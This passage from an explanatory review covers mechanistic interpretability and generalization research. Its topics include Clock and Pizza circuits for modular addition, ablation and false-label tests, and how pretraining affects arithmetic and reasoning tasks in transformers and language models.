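2. The attention layer and the neurons after it add the angles of *a* and *b*. They use the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and the matching one for the sine.
3. For every possible answer *c*, the output layer calculates cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*). This equals 1 for the right answer and is smaller for every other.
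4. The network adds up these values over a few frequencies and picks the *c* with the largest total.

For example, 40 + 30 modulo 59 is 11. The table lists the angles in degrees for the frequencies 3, 17 and 44, and how much each frequency contributes to the scores of three possible answers.

| Frequency | Angle of 40 | Angle of 30 | Sum of the angles | Score of 11 | Score of 12 | Score of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
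| 3 | 12° | 189° | 201° | 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 17 | 189° | 232° | 61° | 1 | −0.24 | 0.08 |
| 44 | 299° | 134° | 73° | 1 | −0.03 | 0.86 |
| Total | | | | 3 | 0.69 | 1.94 |

The answers 31 and 50 tie for second place. At frequency 3 alone, 31 scores 0.994, so a little noise could make the network choose it. With three frequencies, the gap between first and second place grows to 1.06, because the three waves peak together only at 11. A trained network also multiplies the scores by large weights, which widens the gap further.

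### Removing parts of the network

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves. Six frequencies were strong in the vectors that represent the numbers, and the rest of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Periodic weights suggest the procedure but do not prove that the network relies on it, so the researchers used ablation, removing part of a computation and measuring the effect.

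Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Keeping only the components for the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. The output layer reads ten directions from the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When the researchers removed those ten directions, the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.27, worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers (4.73). The circuit is therefore necessary for this network's performance and sufficient to reproduce it. The components outside the circuit slightly worsen the answers.

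The same operations work on copies of the network saved during training, where they serve as progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are missing, so it stays low as long as the network can answer those pairs from memory. Together they divide the run into three phases:

- **Memorization, up to epoch 1,400.** Training loss and excluded loss both fall, while restricted loss stays high.
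- **Circuit formation, up to epoch 9,400.** Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, but ordinary training and test loss hardly change.
- **Cleanup, up to epoch 14,000.** Weight decay removes the memorized solution, and test loss suddenly falls.

At epoch 9,000, test accuracy was still low, although most of the circuit was already there. Low test accuracy can therefore hide a partly learned rule. However, the experimenter can identify which five frequencies to keep only from the finished network, so the measures can explain a run only after it ends. Nanda and colleagues also say they can't predict when the sudden improvement will come.

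### Two procedures with the same accuracy

A slightly different network can solve the same task without multiplying sines and cosines. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention gives every position the same weight. They call Nanda's procedure the Clock and the different one they found in the constant-attention network the Pizza.

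The Pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the direction of the midpoint identifies the answer, much as it would identify a slice of pizza. The procedure works poorly when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is near the centre, where all the slices meet. The score for each frequency is therefore the Clock score multiplied by |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)|, which is close to zero for such pairs.

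In the example, 40 and 30 are 177° apart at frequency 3, so the factor is only 0.03. It is 0.13 at frequency 44 and 0.93 at frequency 17. With the Pizza, the right answer, 11, scores 1.09, and the next-highest answers, 4 and 18, each score 0.93. The Clock also gives 11, but its gap between the right answer and the next-highest is 1.06, compared with 0.16 for the Pizza.

The three frequencies in the example come from Zhong's constant-attention network, which showed the weakness when tested. Keeping only one circle in the vectors that represent the numbers reduced its accuracy to 32.8%, with zero accuracy for certain values of *a* − *b*. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for the standard network. For each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's output scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

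Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the ordinary attention the network kept. As this share rose, networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. But only 34% of all their one-layer transformers had vectors close enough to circles to count as either, as did 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. The others used procedures that the researchers did not work out in detail.

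Later work disputes the division between Clock and Pizza networks. For *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded one of Zhong's Clock networks and one of the Pizza networks and examined the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, the 3,481 pairs of input numbers formed the same filled disc. The Pizza procedure would produce this disc, while the Clock procedure would put every pair on the rim. They conclude that both designs use the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise proposes one abstract procedure behind the various circuits.

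The disc is good evidence against the Clock as a description of what the neurons receive. It does not explain why one network still worked after being reduced to three circles while the other lost 9% of its answers. The researchers are partly describing different stages of the calculation, and what counts as "the same algorithm" depends on how detailed the description is. The dispute matters less for deciding whether the networks learned a rule or memorized answers, because every version calculates the answer from periodic features instead of looking it up.

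### False answers in the training data

Experimenters can also separate memorized answers from calculated ones by replacing some training answers with random wrong answers. No rule predicts these, so a network that reproduces them must have memorized them.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, studied addition modulo 97, mostly using a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and no attention. They trained it on half of the addition table, about 4,700 pairs, and replaced 35% of the answers with random ones. Without weight decay or other regularization, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the training set and the withheld pairs, so it had memorized about 1,600 false answers and also learned the rule.

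To identify each neuron's role, the researchers scored how periodic its weights were. They took the Fourier transform of the weights and divided the sum of the fourth powers of its components by the square of the sum of their squares. The score is high when a few frequencies dominate and falls to 1/97 when all contribute equally. The neurons split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group.

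Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time. Starting with the least periodic neurons lowered accuracy on the false answers, while accuracy on the withheld pairs and the correct training pairs stayed high. When they started with the most periodic neurons, the network lost the rule but kept the false answers. General damage to the network would have lowered both kinds of accuracy together, so the two opposite results are stronger evidence than either would be alone.

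With strong weight decay, the network stopped reproducing the false answers and gave the true sums instead. Its training accuracy levelled off at about 65%, the share of correct labels, while its accuracy on withheld pairs was 100%. Someone who monitored only training accuracy would have taken this for a failure. Very strong weight decay eventually destroyed the rule too, because it shrank all the weights towards zero.

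In one-layer transformers, weight decay also increased the share of periodic neurons, and the models needed it to ignore the false answers. But the main removal experiments used the simpler network, so the clean separation may not fully carry over to transformers.

This control requires the experimenter to record how often the network gives the false answer and how often it gives the true one, because it can also give neither. The removal step also requires a known signature of the rule, such as periodicity. For column addition or two-hop questions, false answers would still measure memorization, but the experimenter would need another way to tell the neurons apart.

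### Information the network holds but does not use

A common way to inspect a network is to train a probe, a simple model that predicts some quantity from the network's activations. If a probe can predict the sum *a* + *b* from activations in the middle of a network, those activations contain that information, but the network doesn't necessarily use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore distinguishes the information a model represents from the way the model transforms and combines it.

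The modular-addition networks contain such unused information. Nanda's network stored a sixth frequency that its later parts barely used, and a probe for that frequency would presumably have succeeded. Zhong's Pizza network had three additional circles that could make up for the weak spots of the three main ones, but they played no significant role in its answers. The additional circles alone gave 16.7% accuracy, while the main circles gave 99.7%.

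A probe result should therefore be paired with a removal test. *Where Grokking Happens* (Yang, 2026) used both on two-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 47. In all twelve main runs, the network memorized first and generalized later. Between memorization and generalization, probes became better at reading the sum from the first attention layer. The damage from removing the corresponding frequencies also grew, by 2.79 bits per problem on withheld pairs and 1.09 bits on training pairs. The frequencies thus matter more for generalization, though the network also uses them for the training pairs.

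Yang also tested a proposed account of grokking in which the neuron layers first memorize the examples and attention then takes over. To measure how much each part contributes, Yang replaced the activations of every possible combination of parts with their averages. At the last checkpoint before generalization, attention already contributed 0.33 bits per example more to the training answers than the neuron layers did. Attention contributed more in all twelve runs, the opposite of the prediction. Yang concludes that the network recodes a circuit spread over several parts rather than switching from one part to another.

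The sum was easiest to read at the end of the network, but Yang notes that this doesn't establish the order of the computation, since a later layer may carry forward what an earlier one calculated. Yang fixed the main tests before computing their results, which lowers the risk of picking favourable ones, although the plan was not registered with an outside body. One of these tests failed because a pattern linking network shape to the role of early attention held for modulus 43 but not for 53.

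### Several circuits for one function

Removing and keeping parts of a network can show that a circuit is sufficient without showing that it is the only sufficient one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute two-bit XOR, using two hidden layers of three neurons each so that it was small enough to examine every possibility. XOR has several equivalent formulas, such as "*x* or *y*, but not both" and "*x* without *y*, or *y* without *x*". An explanation has to specify which formula the network uses and where.

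The researchers searched for every part of the network that could compute XOR perfectly by itself and found 85. On average, each could be interpreted as a sequence of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. They also started from two candidate formulas and looked for neurons that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps. As in the two-hop experiments, they swapped in activations from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas passed this test perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

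The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number but did not remove the ambiguity. Choosing the simplest circuit doesn't resolve it either, because the network doesn't necessarily use the smaller of two circuits that could each produce its output.

Two-bit XOR has only four inputs, even if training adds noise to them, so a wrong explanation could easily fit them by coincidence. This is much less likely for Nanda's formula, which has to match 113 scores for each of 12,769 pairs. Méloux and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by arguing that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks has to show why. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 sufficient circuits in the last few layers alone. Gray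 allows for this and claims only that the cellular-automaton networks compute XOR, not that the extracted circuit is unique.

A circuit that looks right can also be incomplete. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) examined five-layer transformers that had to follow two links in a row within their input. The expected circuit has four units, which find the matching items and copy the result. In one network, these four units alone reached 59.4% accuracy, while the whole network reached 93.8%. In a second network, the four units reached 71.9%. An automated search repeatedly found a few additional units that raised accuracy but are not in any textbook version of the circuit.

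An analysis can also miss a circuit by describing the network in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime use the same circuit as networks trained on addition. They had seemed to use nearly all frequencies, which made their method look much less interpretable, but this was due to the choice of Fourier transform. Modulo 59, every number except 0 is a power of 2, so multiplying numbers amounts to adding exponents: 8 × 16 = 2³ × 2⁴ = 2⁷ = 128, which is 10 modulo 59. When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent, the network's weights use few frequencies, as they do for addition. A periodicity score like Doshi's, applied to the numbers in their usual order, could mistake such a network's rule-computing neurons for memorizing ones.

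### Matching the check to the claim

| Claim about the network | Check that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| It solves new inputs of a given kind | Accuracy on a suitable held-out set | Which procedure it uses |
| It holds a certain quantity | A probe predicts the quantity from activations | Whether the answer depends on it |
| Its answers depend on a part | Removing the part lowers accuracy | Whether the damage is specific to the rule |
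| A part is enough for the task | The part works alone | Whether other parts are enough too |
| A part stores an intermediate step | Swapping in its value from another input changes the answer as predicted | Whether another algorithm predicts the same change |
| It memorizes examples | It reproduces false training answers | Whether it answers the correct examples from memory |

A late rise in test accuracy doesn't establish that a circuit has formed. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes "fake grokking", in which accuracy rises late but the two-step circuit for joining facts is missing. The paper covers only transformers that reuse the same weights across layers. In its experiments, networks followed the same reasoning paths before and after genuine grokking, and what they had learned transferred poorly to new facts.

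These checks apply only to the inputs on which the experimenter runs them. Nanda's evidence for the Clock comes from a random split. A network that computed the Clock formula accurately for every number would have no holes in its accuracy, because its score for an answer *c* depends only on *a* + *b* − *c*. But Hu and colleagues' modular-addition networks had holes when a square of the addition table was missing from training, so they can't have computed the formula accurately throughout the table.

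An average can hide such a failure. The Clock formula explained 95% of the variance in the outputs of Nanda's network. Hu's withheld square makes up 8.3% of its table, so if the outputs vary equally everywhere, a formula could fit perfectly outside the square, explain only 40% of the variance inside it, and still explain 95% overall. The experimenter should calculate the fit and the restricted loss separately for the withheld region. If the formula fits outside the square and fails inside, the network has learned a procedure that works only near its training pairs. If the formula's components are present inside but other activations outweigh them, removing those activations should correct the network's answers there.

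Inspection can also explain why a network succeeds outside the training distribution. In *Assign and Add*, the network had to add numbers that appeared as variables, in combinations missing from training. *Assign and Add* found that the network had learned two modules separately, one that looks up a variable's value and the Fourier circuit for addition in the second layer. It handled the new combinations by using one after the other.

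## Adding pretraining to a controlled experiment

The networks whose circuits researchers traced were trained only on the task under study. Language models learn arithmetic and logic alongside a large amount of other text, which may change what they learn from the same examples. An experimenter can test this by keeping the controlled task the same and changing only the other training.

| Design | What the experimenter controls | What stays unknown |
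|---|---|---|
| Give the same task data to a fresh and a pretrained network | Architecture and task data | Which part of the earlier training mattered, and whether it contained the test problems |
| Fine-tune from successive checkpoints of one pretraining run | The same, plus the corpus and the amount of pretraining | Which texts in the corpus mattered |
| Plant invented facts in a corpus and train from scratch | How often each fact occurs and in what wording | Whether a larger network with a more varied corpus would learn them the same way |
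| Train on synthetic data before natural text | The synthetic data and its share of training | Whether an effect would survive other settings or longer training |

### The same sums for a fresh and a pretrained network

Hu and colleagues used the first design for base-9 addition with the Llama-2-7B architecture. Pretraining removed the drop in accuracy on the withheld square when the sums were written in digits, but not when they were written in letters.

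The pretrained model's accuracy with digits on numbers longer than those in training was 91.9% for four-digit numbers, 74.1% for five and 51.5% for six. If every column had the same independent chance of an error at any length, 91.9% at four digits would imply about 88% at six.

Equal training time would also favour the pretrained network. GPT-2's training loss fell much more slowly when training started from random weights, so an experimenter should train the fresh network until it fits the data as well as the pretrained one.

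### Did fine-tuning teach the rule of addition?

Hu and colleagues also tried to make pretrained models follow the rule explicitly. Their 2024 method, rule-following fine-tuning, puts a short Python program for column addition into the input. The model learns to write out the program's execution, quoting a line, taking the last digit off each number, adding the two digits and the carry, and updating the answer. All the training sums had one to five digits.

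Llama-2-7B then solved 91.1% of nine-digit sums (90.1% in an appendix table), while the same model trained with an ordinary scratchpad stayed below 40%. GPT-3.5 solved more than 95% of 12-digit sums after fine-tuning on only 100 examples. The paper's description of the setup lists about 500,000 training examples for Llama, but its results and appendix list 150,000. Even the smaller figure is 1,500 times the number used for GPT-3.5.

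A hundred examples are too few to teach addition from scratch. By a count that is not in the paper, a hundred sums of two random five-digit numbers, the longest allowed, would miss about 19 of the 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, and about two-thirds of random 12-digit sums would need at least one of those. Even a network that treats 4+7 and 7+4 as the same fact would be missing a combination in about a fifth of the 12-digit sums. GPT-3.5 failed on fewer than 5%, so it had almost certainly learned the single-digit sums in pretraining.

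GPT-3.5 could also follow written rules to some extent before any fine-tuning. With five worked examples of the rule-following format in its prompt, it did well on base-9 sums, while ordinary scratchpads and direct answers did much worse. Hu and colleagues suggest that models acquire a general ability to follow rules in pretraining and that stronger models need fewer examples to use it. With 20,000 examples, Llama-2-70B matched Llama-2-7B, which is a tenth of its size.

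The program may matter less than the detailed steps. When the researchers removed the program from the input but kept the quoted lines in the output, accuracy hardly changed. Without the quoted lines, accuracy dropped significantly. The fine-tuning seems to have taught the models to write out, in a reliable order, small steps they could mostly do already.

Training a fresh network on the same transcripts would test whether the model's success depended on pretraining, but Hu and colleagues did not report such a run. It is feasible for Llama-2-7B, whose architecture is public. If the fresh network also reached about 91% on nine-digit sums, the transcripts alone would be enough to teach the procedure. If it fitted the training sums but failed on longer ones, the pretrained model's success would have depended on what it had learned in pretraining.

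### Borrowing length from a related task

An experimenter can avoid an unknown pretraining corpus by training a new network on a second task with known data. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers simultaneously on a main task with short examples and one or two auxiliary tasks with examples up to twice as long.

In one experiment, the main task was addition with up to 16 digits, with all numbers reversed. The two auxiliary tasks used numbers with up to 32 digits. One was to add each column without carrying, and the other was to mark the columns that receive a carry. For 47+48, written as 74+84, the first gives 580 and the second gives 010. Adding these digit by digit gives 590, which is 95 reversed with a padding zero.

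Networks trained only on the sums failed beyond 16 digits. With the auxiliary tasks, the better runs solved sums about as long as the auxiliary examples. Longer subtraction problems and longer multiplication problems with written steps also helped. Similar transfer occurred in string tasks and mazes. Training on shortest paths through larger mazes helped networks trace a depth-first search, and vice versa.

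Longer inputs alone were not enough. When the auxiliary task was to copy the first number of a longer sum, addition did not improve beyond 16 digits. Training on reversing longer strings did not help with copying strings, either. But copying one number, unlike subtraction, never requires a network to match digits between two numbers, so the network may be transferring its ability to align digits rather than anything specific to addition.

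The two column tasks also teach the network to add and to carry in columns 17 to 32, so the test withholds only the combination of the two, much as Venuto and Venuto's placeholder copies left only the combination of facts untested. Accuracy stayed low on sums longer than 32 digits, so the networks had not learned a procedure that works at every length. Transfer was strongest when the maximum lengths of the two kinds of task were within a factor of two of each other.

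Success depended heavily on the initial weights. Five networks trained on identical data gave noticeably different results, and accuracy on 17- to 32-digit sums kept fluctuating during training. Cai and colleagues used these fluctuations to look for a cause. They replaced the output of each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) with its average and recorded how much accuracy each task lost. At checkpoints where transfer worked better, the two tasks tended to depend on the same heads. The copying control did not show this pattern. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that the main task reuses what the network learned for the auxiliary one.

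### Fine-tuning from successive checkpoints

Cai and colleagues then asked whether ordinary pretraining can act as an auxiliary task. They took published checkpoints of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, from pretraining steps 160,000 to 2.56 million and fine-tuned them on reversed addition and on finding shortest paths through mazes. On both tasks, models fine-tuned from later checkpoints generalized better to longer inputs.

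Before fine-tuning, the model scored close to zero on reversed addition, and the symbols for the maze's points were new to it, so it had not learned either task in pretraining. However, the natural text and code in its corpus probably included ordinary addition, and skills such as matching digits could carry over to the reversed format.

Comparing checkpoints from one pretraining run avoids the differences in architecture and corpus that complicate comparisons between separate models, but it can't identify which texts helped. The earliest checkpoint was also far from an untrained network, so the experiment shows a trend with more pretraining but doesn't measure the total effect. To test whether a particular kind of text helps, such as arithmetic, an experimenter could pretrain two networks on corpora that differ only in whether they include it, as Zeng and colleagues' filtering makes possible.

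Transfer between tasks also occurred in SmolLM, and copying the first number again did not help. But unlike the networks trained from scratch, SmolLM could copy strings longer than its fine-tuning examples without any auxiliary task.

### What pretraining changes in copying and retrieval

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) examines copying more closely, along with retrieval. In a retrieval task, the model gets a string and a query symbol and must output the symbol next to the query in the string. If the query occurs more than once, the task specifies whether to use the first or the last occurrence. The paper predicts whether models can generalize a task to longer strings by checking whether a program for it exists in C-RASP[pos], a restricted language related to RASP-L. The theory treats retrieving the symbol to the left or right of the query as equally hard,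 and does the same for copying forward or backward.

The table compares the predictions with results from two kinds of experiment. The researchers first prompted pretrained Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on strings of up to 50 symbols. They then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on strings of up to 100 symbols and tested it on strings of 101 to 200 symbols.

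| Task | Predicted to extend to longer strings | Prompted models, up to 50 symbols | Fine-tuned GPT-2, 101 to 200 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy distinct symbols forward | Yes | Nearly perfect | Perfect |
| Copy distinct symbols backward | Yes | Worse than forward | Perfect |
| Copy repeated symbols forward | No | Nearly perfect | Worse |
| Find the symbol after the first occurrence | Yes | Poor | Perfect |
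| Find the symbol after the last occurrence | No | Poor | Worse |

Every prompted model did better in the forward or rightward direction than in the opposite one. This held even when the prompt contained examples but no instructions, so words such as "right" did not cause the difference. After fine-tuning, the difference between directions largely disappeared, but the theory's predicted difference between tasks remained.

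The researchers trace the difference in direction to two kinds of attention head. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copies the symbol that followed it, whereas an anti-induction head copies the symbol that preceded it. Removing the induction heads severely impaired forward copying and hardly affected backward copying, while removing the anti-induction heads had the opposite effect. Fine-tuning on one direction strengthened the heads that perform it. In ordinary text, continuing a sequence presumably helps predict the next symbol far more often than reversing one does, although the study did not analyse the pretraining data.

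The models copied repeated symbols almost perfectly, which seems to contradict the theory, but the strings were short. With meaningless Latin-like paragraphs of about 500 tokens, the models made occasional errors. These errors began almost exclusively at tokens that had more than one possible successor in the paragraph, where copying by matching the last symbol becomes ambiguous.

The theory is about strings longer than those in training, so it does not strictly predict equal accuracy in both directions on short ones. Fine-tuning provides better evidence that the difference comes from pretraining. However, the experiments covered only one fine-tuned model and did not include a network of the same size trained from scratch. The researchers reported accuracy only for runs whose training loss converged to zero, so the results do not show how often training fails.

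### Planting invented facts

An experimenter can control what a network learns from its corpus by adding facts about things that don't exist. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) invented two categories, valins, which are typically poor, and pezzdens, which are typically fast. They trained a GPT-2 network with 68 million parameters from scratch on about 2.1 million samples based on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and added stories about the categories at regular intervals.

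Some of the added stories repeated the fact ("valins are poor"), some described individual poor valins, some described a valin who was not poor, and others gave a context that strengthened or weakened the link, such as a flood or a prize. Networks trained on one kind of story could then be compared with a network trained on all of them.

For each test sentence, Mun and colleagues subtracted the log probability of the most likely next word from that of the feature word. They then checked whether a network ranked the sentences sensibly. For example, "poor" should be more likely after "The valins with no coins are" than after "The valins are". The network trained on all kinds of story had the best overall score, 0.51. The scores were 0.49 for context-dependent stories, 0.47 for pure repetition, 0.45 for individual examples and about 0.4 for exceptions. They conclude that a mixture teaches the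 most flexible knowledge.

However, random guessing would score about 0.5, and a simple shortcut explains the pattern for repetition. The table shows what a network would do on the four comparisons if it expected "poor" mainly when "valins are" came immediately before it.

| Sentence that should make "poor" more likely | Sentence that should make it less likely | Shortcut | Network trained on repetition |
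|---|---|---|---|
| The valins with no coins are | The valins are | Fails | 0.03 |
| The valins are | The short valins are (a small difference either way is allowed) | Passes | 0.90 |
| The short valins are | The valins with a lot of coins are | Passes | At least 0.86 |
| The valins with a lot of coins are | The rich valins are | Fails | At most 0.13 |

The test sentences therefore vary a context's meaning and position together. Comparing "The penniless valins are" with "The short valins are" would remove the difference in position. The networks trained on other stories also scored at least 0.86 and at most 0.13, respectively, on the last two comparisons, so position may have affected them too. Their scores did differ on the first two comparisons. Training on context-dependent stories raised the first score from 0.03 to 0.62 but gave 0.35 on the second.

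To keep the invented facts separate, Mun and colleagues removed the words for the features, such as "fast", from the original stories. A drawback is that this also removed sentences from which a network could have learned what those words mean, and therefore why "rich valins" should not be poor.

The mixture's advantage is small, and the mixed network saw a larger set of stories once, while the single-type networks went through theirs four times. The reported uncertainty covers only variation between checkpoints, so we can't tell from it how much another seed would change the ranking. Repeated statements also tended to go with lower scores in pretrained models with public corpora, but the correlations were weak and not statistically significant.

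### Synthetic data before natural text

If controlled tasks teach useful skills, training on them first might help a network learn language. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (2026) with balanced brackets, cellular automata whose update rules are random neural networks, and artificial declarations of names that the model must later look up. They also tested code as a non-synthetic alternative. Earlier studies had reported gains from training in this order, including up to 8.6% lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from cellular automata.

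Stern and colleagues reproduced one of these experiments with a 400-million-parameter network and found a 5.4% improvement. They then reduced the scale of the token vectors' random initial values. This alone improved the network without synthetic data by 9.0%, and the network with synthetic data no longer outperformed it. The apparent benefit of the first stage had depended on a poorly initialized baseline.

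With better initialization, the synthetic stage still helped when it was added to training on 50 or 100 million tokens of natural text, but no longer at one billion. It never helped when it took computing time away from natural text. Even repeated passes over the same 100 million tokens gave a lower loss than using part of the computing time for synthetic data. The synthetic stage also gave no gain for an 881-million-parameter network trained on 50 billion tokens.

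The networks also forgot the synthetic data. Their loss on brackets and cellular automata began to rise as soon as training switched to natural text, and the same happened with code. When this data made up 5% of every batch, the networks kept improving on it, but their loss on natural text did not fall significantly. The settings for these longer runs were not tuned, so mixing could still have a small benefit.

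A network with a high loss on the old task may still retain some of what it learned. For example, it may relearn brackets from fewer examples than a fresh network needs. An experimenter can test for this by training both networks on the same small set of bracket strings and counting the examples each needs to reach a given accuracy. The fresh network's initialization and learning rate need tuning first, because otherwise the pretrained network's faster start could again reflect a weak baseline.

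## Comparing controlled results with pretrained language models

If a small transformer learns column addition from scratch, researchers know that its architecture can represent the procedure and that training can find it. They still don't know whether a particular pretrained language model adds in columns, because that model learned from different data and may have learned a shortcut that predicts web text well enough.

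When a model trained from scratch fails to learn a rule, the result supports an even narrower conclusion, that these data and training settings did not produce the rule. Altabaa and colleagues trained networks on the parity of eight bits with 65,536 examples. Only 256 such strings exist, so each came up about 2,048 times during training, and a lookup table with 256 entries could have answered them all. Yet accuracy on a sample of the training examples stayed between 49.7% and 59.1%. Capacity is an unlikely cause, since the networks in Power's grokking experiments stored thousands of answers. The training recipe is a likelier one, because every run used one learning rate, no weight decay and 2,048 updates. With a different mix of string lengths, Saxena's transformers learned parity even for 128 bits.

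Mathematical proofs that no transformer can solve a task apply to pretrained models only if the models meet the proofs' assumptions. Most of these proofs cover a single pass through the network. A transformer that is allowed to write intermediate tokens can in theory carry out any computation, given enough of them.

Researchers therefore have to test a pretrained model to know what it does. Controlled experiments can give them hypotheses, and they have tested some of these on language models.

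### The same tasks for small networks and language models

Altabaa and colleagues made the most direct comparison in October 2026, with 19 tasks on bit strings, lists, brackets and graphs. They ran three tests:

- **New inputs of the same size.** They trained four-layer networks from scratch on inputs of one size, from 8 to 256, with 256 to 65,536 examples and five seeds for each setting.
- **Longer inputs.** They trained networks on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, trying 27 combinations of network size and position encoding.
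- **Pretrained models.** They gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a description of each task in plain English and three solved examples, with inputs of up to size 128. They disabled reasoning, so the models had to answer without first writing out intermediate steps.

On most tasks, a model passed if its accuracy at the largest size was at least 90% of the way from chance to perfect. A task counted as solved if at least one run or one language model passed. The pretrained models were not tested on two of the tasks, which depend on hidden positions that a network can only learn from many examples. The remaining 17 compare as follows.

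| | Pretrained models solved it | Pretrained models failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Networks trained from scratch solved it** | Are all bits 1? | Majority; looking up a position in a list; nested brackets of limited depth, with one type and with two; one-hop induction |
| **Networks trained from scratch failed** | Is this arrow in the graph? | Parity; looking up several bits and combining them (two tasks); binary addition; nested brackets of any depth, with one type and with two; two-hop and three-hop induction; reachability in directed and in undirected graphs |

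In one-hop induction, the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it. Two-hop and three-hop induction repeat this step from the new position.

The models trained from scratch and the pretrained models have the same outcome on 11 of the 17 tasks, but on 10 of these both fail. Predicting that the pretrained models would fail every task would have been right on 15. If the two sets of outcomes were unrelated, about 10 would match by chance. On these tasks, success from scratch is almost no help in predicting whether a language model will succeed without reasoning.

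The study's main aim was to compare seven theories of what transformers can do. Six replace the transformer with a simpler mathematical object and predict that a task is easy if the object can do it. The seventh, Sensitivity, concerns what training can find. The table shows how many outcomes each theory predicted correctly. The paper does not make the comparison in the last row.

| Theory | Basis for its predictions | New inputs of the same size | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
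|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each position attends to exactly one earlier position | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | The same circuits, with gates that compare a sum to a threshold | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | Programs that count the earlier positions meeting a condition | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
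| MPC | Many machines that exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | How much information has to pass from the start of the input to the rest | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | How many single bits would change the answer if flipped | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always predict failure | | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

C-RASP predicts the results of networks trained from scratch clearly better than assuming that every task fails, but no theory clearly beats that assumption for pretrained models. TC⁰ and MPC do worst because they predict that 17 of the 19 tasks are easy. A theory can also make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. Several theories correctly predict that parity is hard, because their simplified transformers can't compute it, but Altabaa's networks failed to learn even the training examples.

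### Why the outcomes differ

Five of the six disagreements are tasks that only the small networks solved. In each case the two kinds of model were given different versions of the task, which may explain much of the gap.

On majority, the pretrained models succeeded only on short strings. About a fifth of random 128-bit strings contain 63, 64 or 65 ones. A model that estimated the share of ones only roughly, and guessed on these strings, would get about 90% of all strings right, short of the pass mark, which corresponds to about 95%. The small networks had trained on up to 65,536 labelled strings of the same length as the test strings, and this training rewarded precision.

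In the lookup task, the small networks had a separate token for every position in the list and could learn where each one pointed. A language model has to find, for example, the 97th letter in a line of letters separated by spaces. This requires some form of counting, which the small networks could avoid.

In the bracket tasks, a model must list the symbols that may legally come next after each prefix of a string. A string of 128 bracket pairs requires 257 lists, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If mistakes are independent, a model needs to get 99.96% of the lists right to pass. The small networks predicted each list directly at its position in the string, whereas the language models had to write out all 257 in order.

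One-hop induction is close to the retrieval task that Veitsman's prompted models did poorly on. Pretrained models have induction heads for this kind of copying. But Altabaa's strings use only four symbols, so the last symbol of a 128-symbol string has about 30 earlier occurrences, with up to three different successors. An induction head that draws on many of these occurrences at once could easily fail to single out the most recent one.

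Checking whether an arrow occurs in a graph was the exception in the other direction. The small networks failed when training scored only the final answer. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list of arrows and trained the network to label each arrow as a match or not. With these changes, networks solved every size except 128, where the best seed scored 0.87 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The original network design could therefore represent the lookup. Altabaa and colleagues made both changes together, so the result does not show which one mattered.

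### The same language model with reasoning enabled

Altabaa and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with medium reasoning on the same prompts. It then solved most tasks up to size 128, except the bracket tasks, binary addition, and looking up three bits and combining them with AND. The researchers suspect the answer format caused the failures on the bracket tasks. On binary addition, between 3% and 25% of answers hit the length limit, depending on the format, but excluding these would not have changed the result.

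With reasoning, GPT-5 solved parity, reachability and three-hop induction, which the small networks and GPT-5 without reasoning could not. The table of shared failures describes what the models could do in a single pass under these conditions, and is little evidence about a language model that can write out its steps. Cho's networks similarly solved parity on much longer strings once they could write down the running result.

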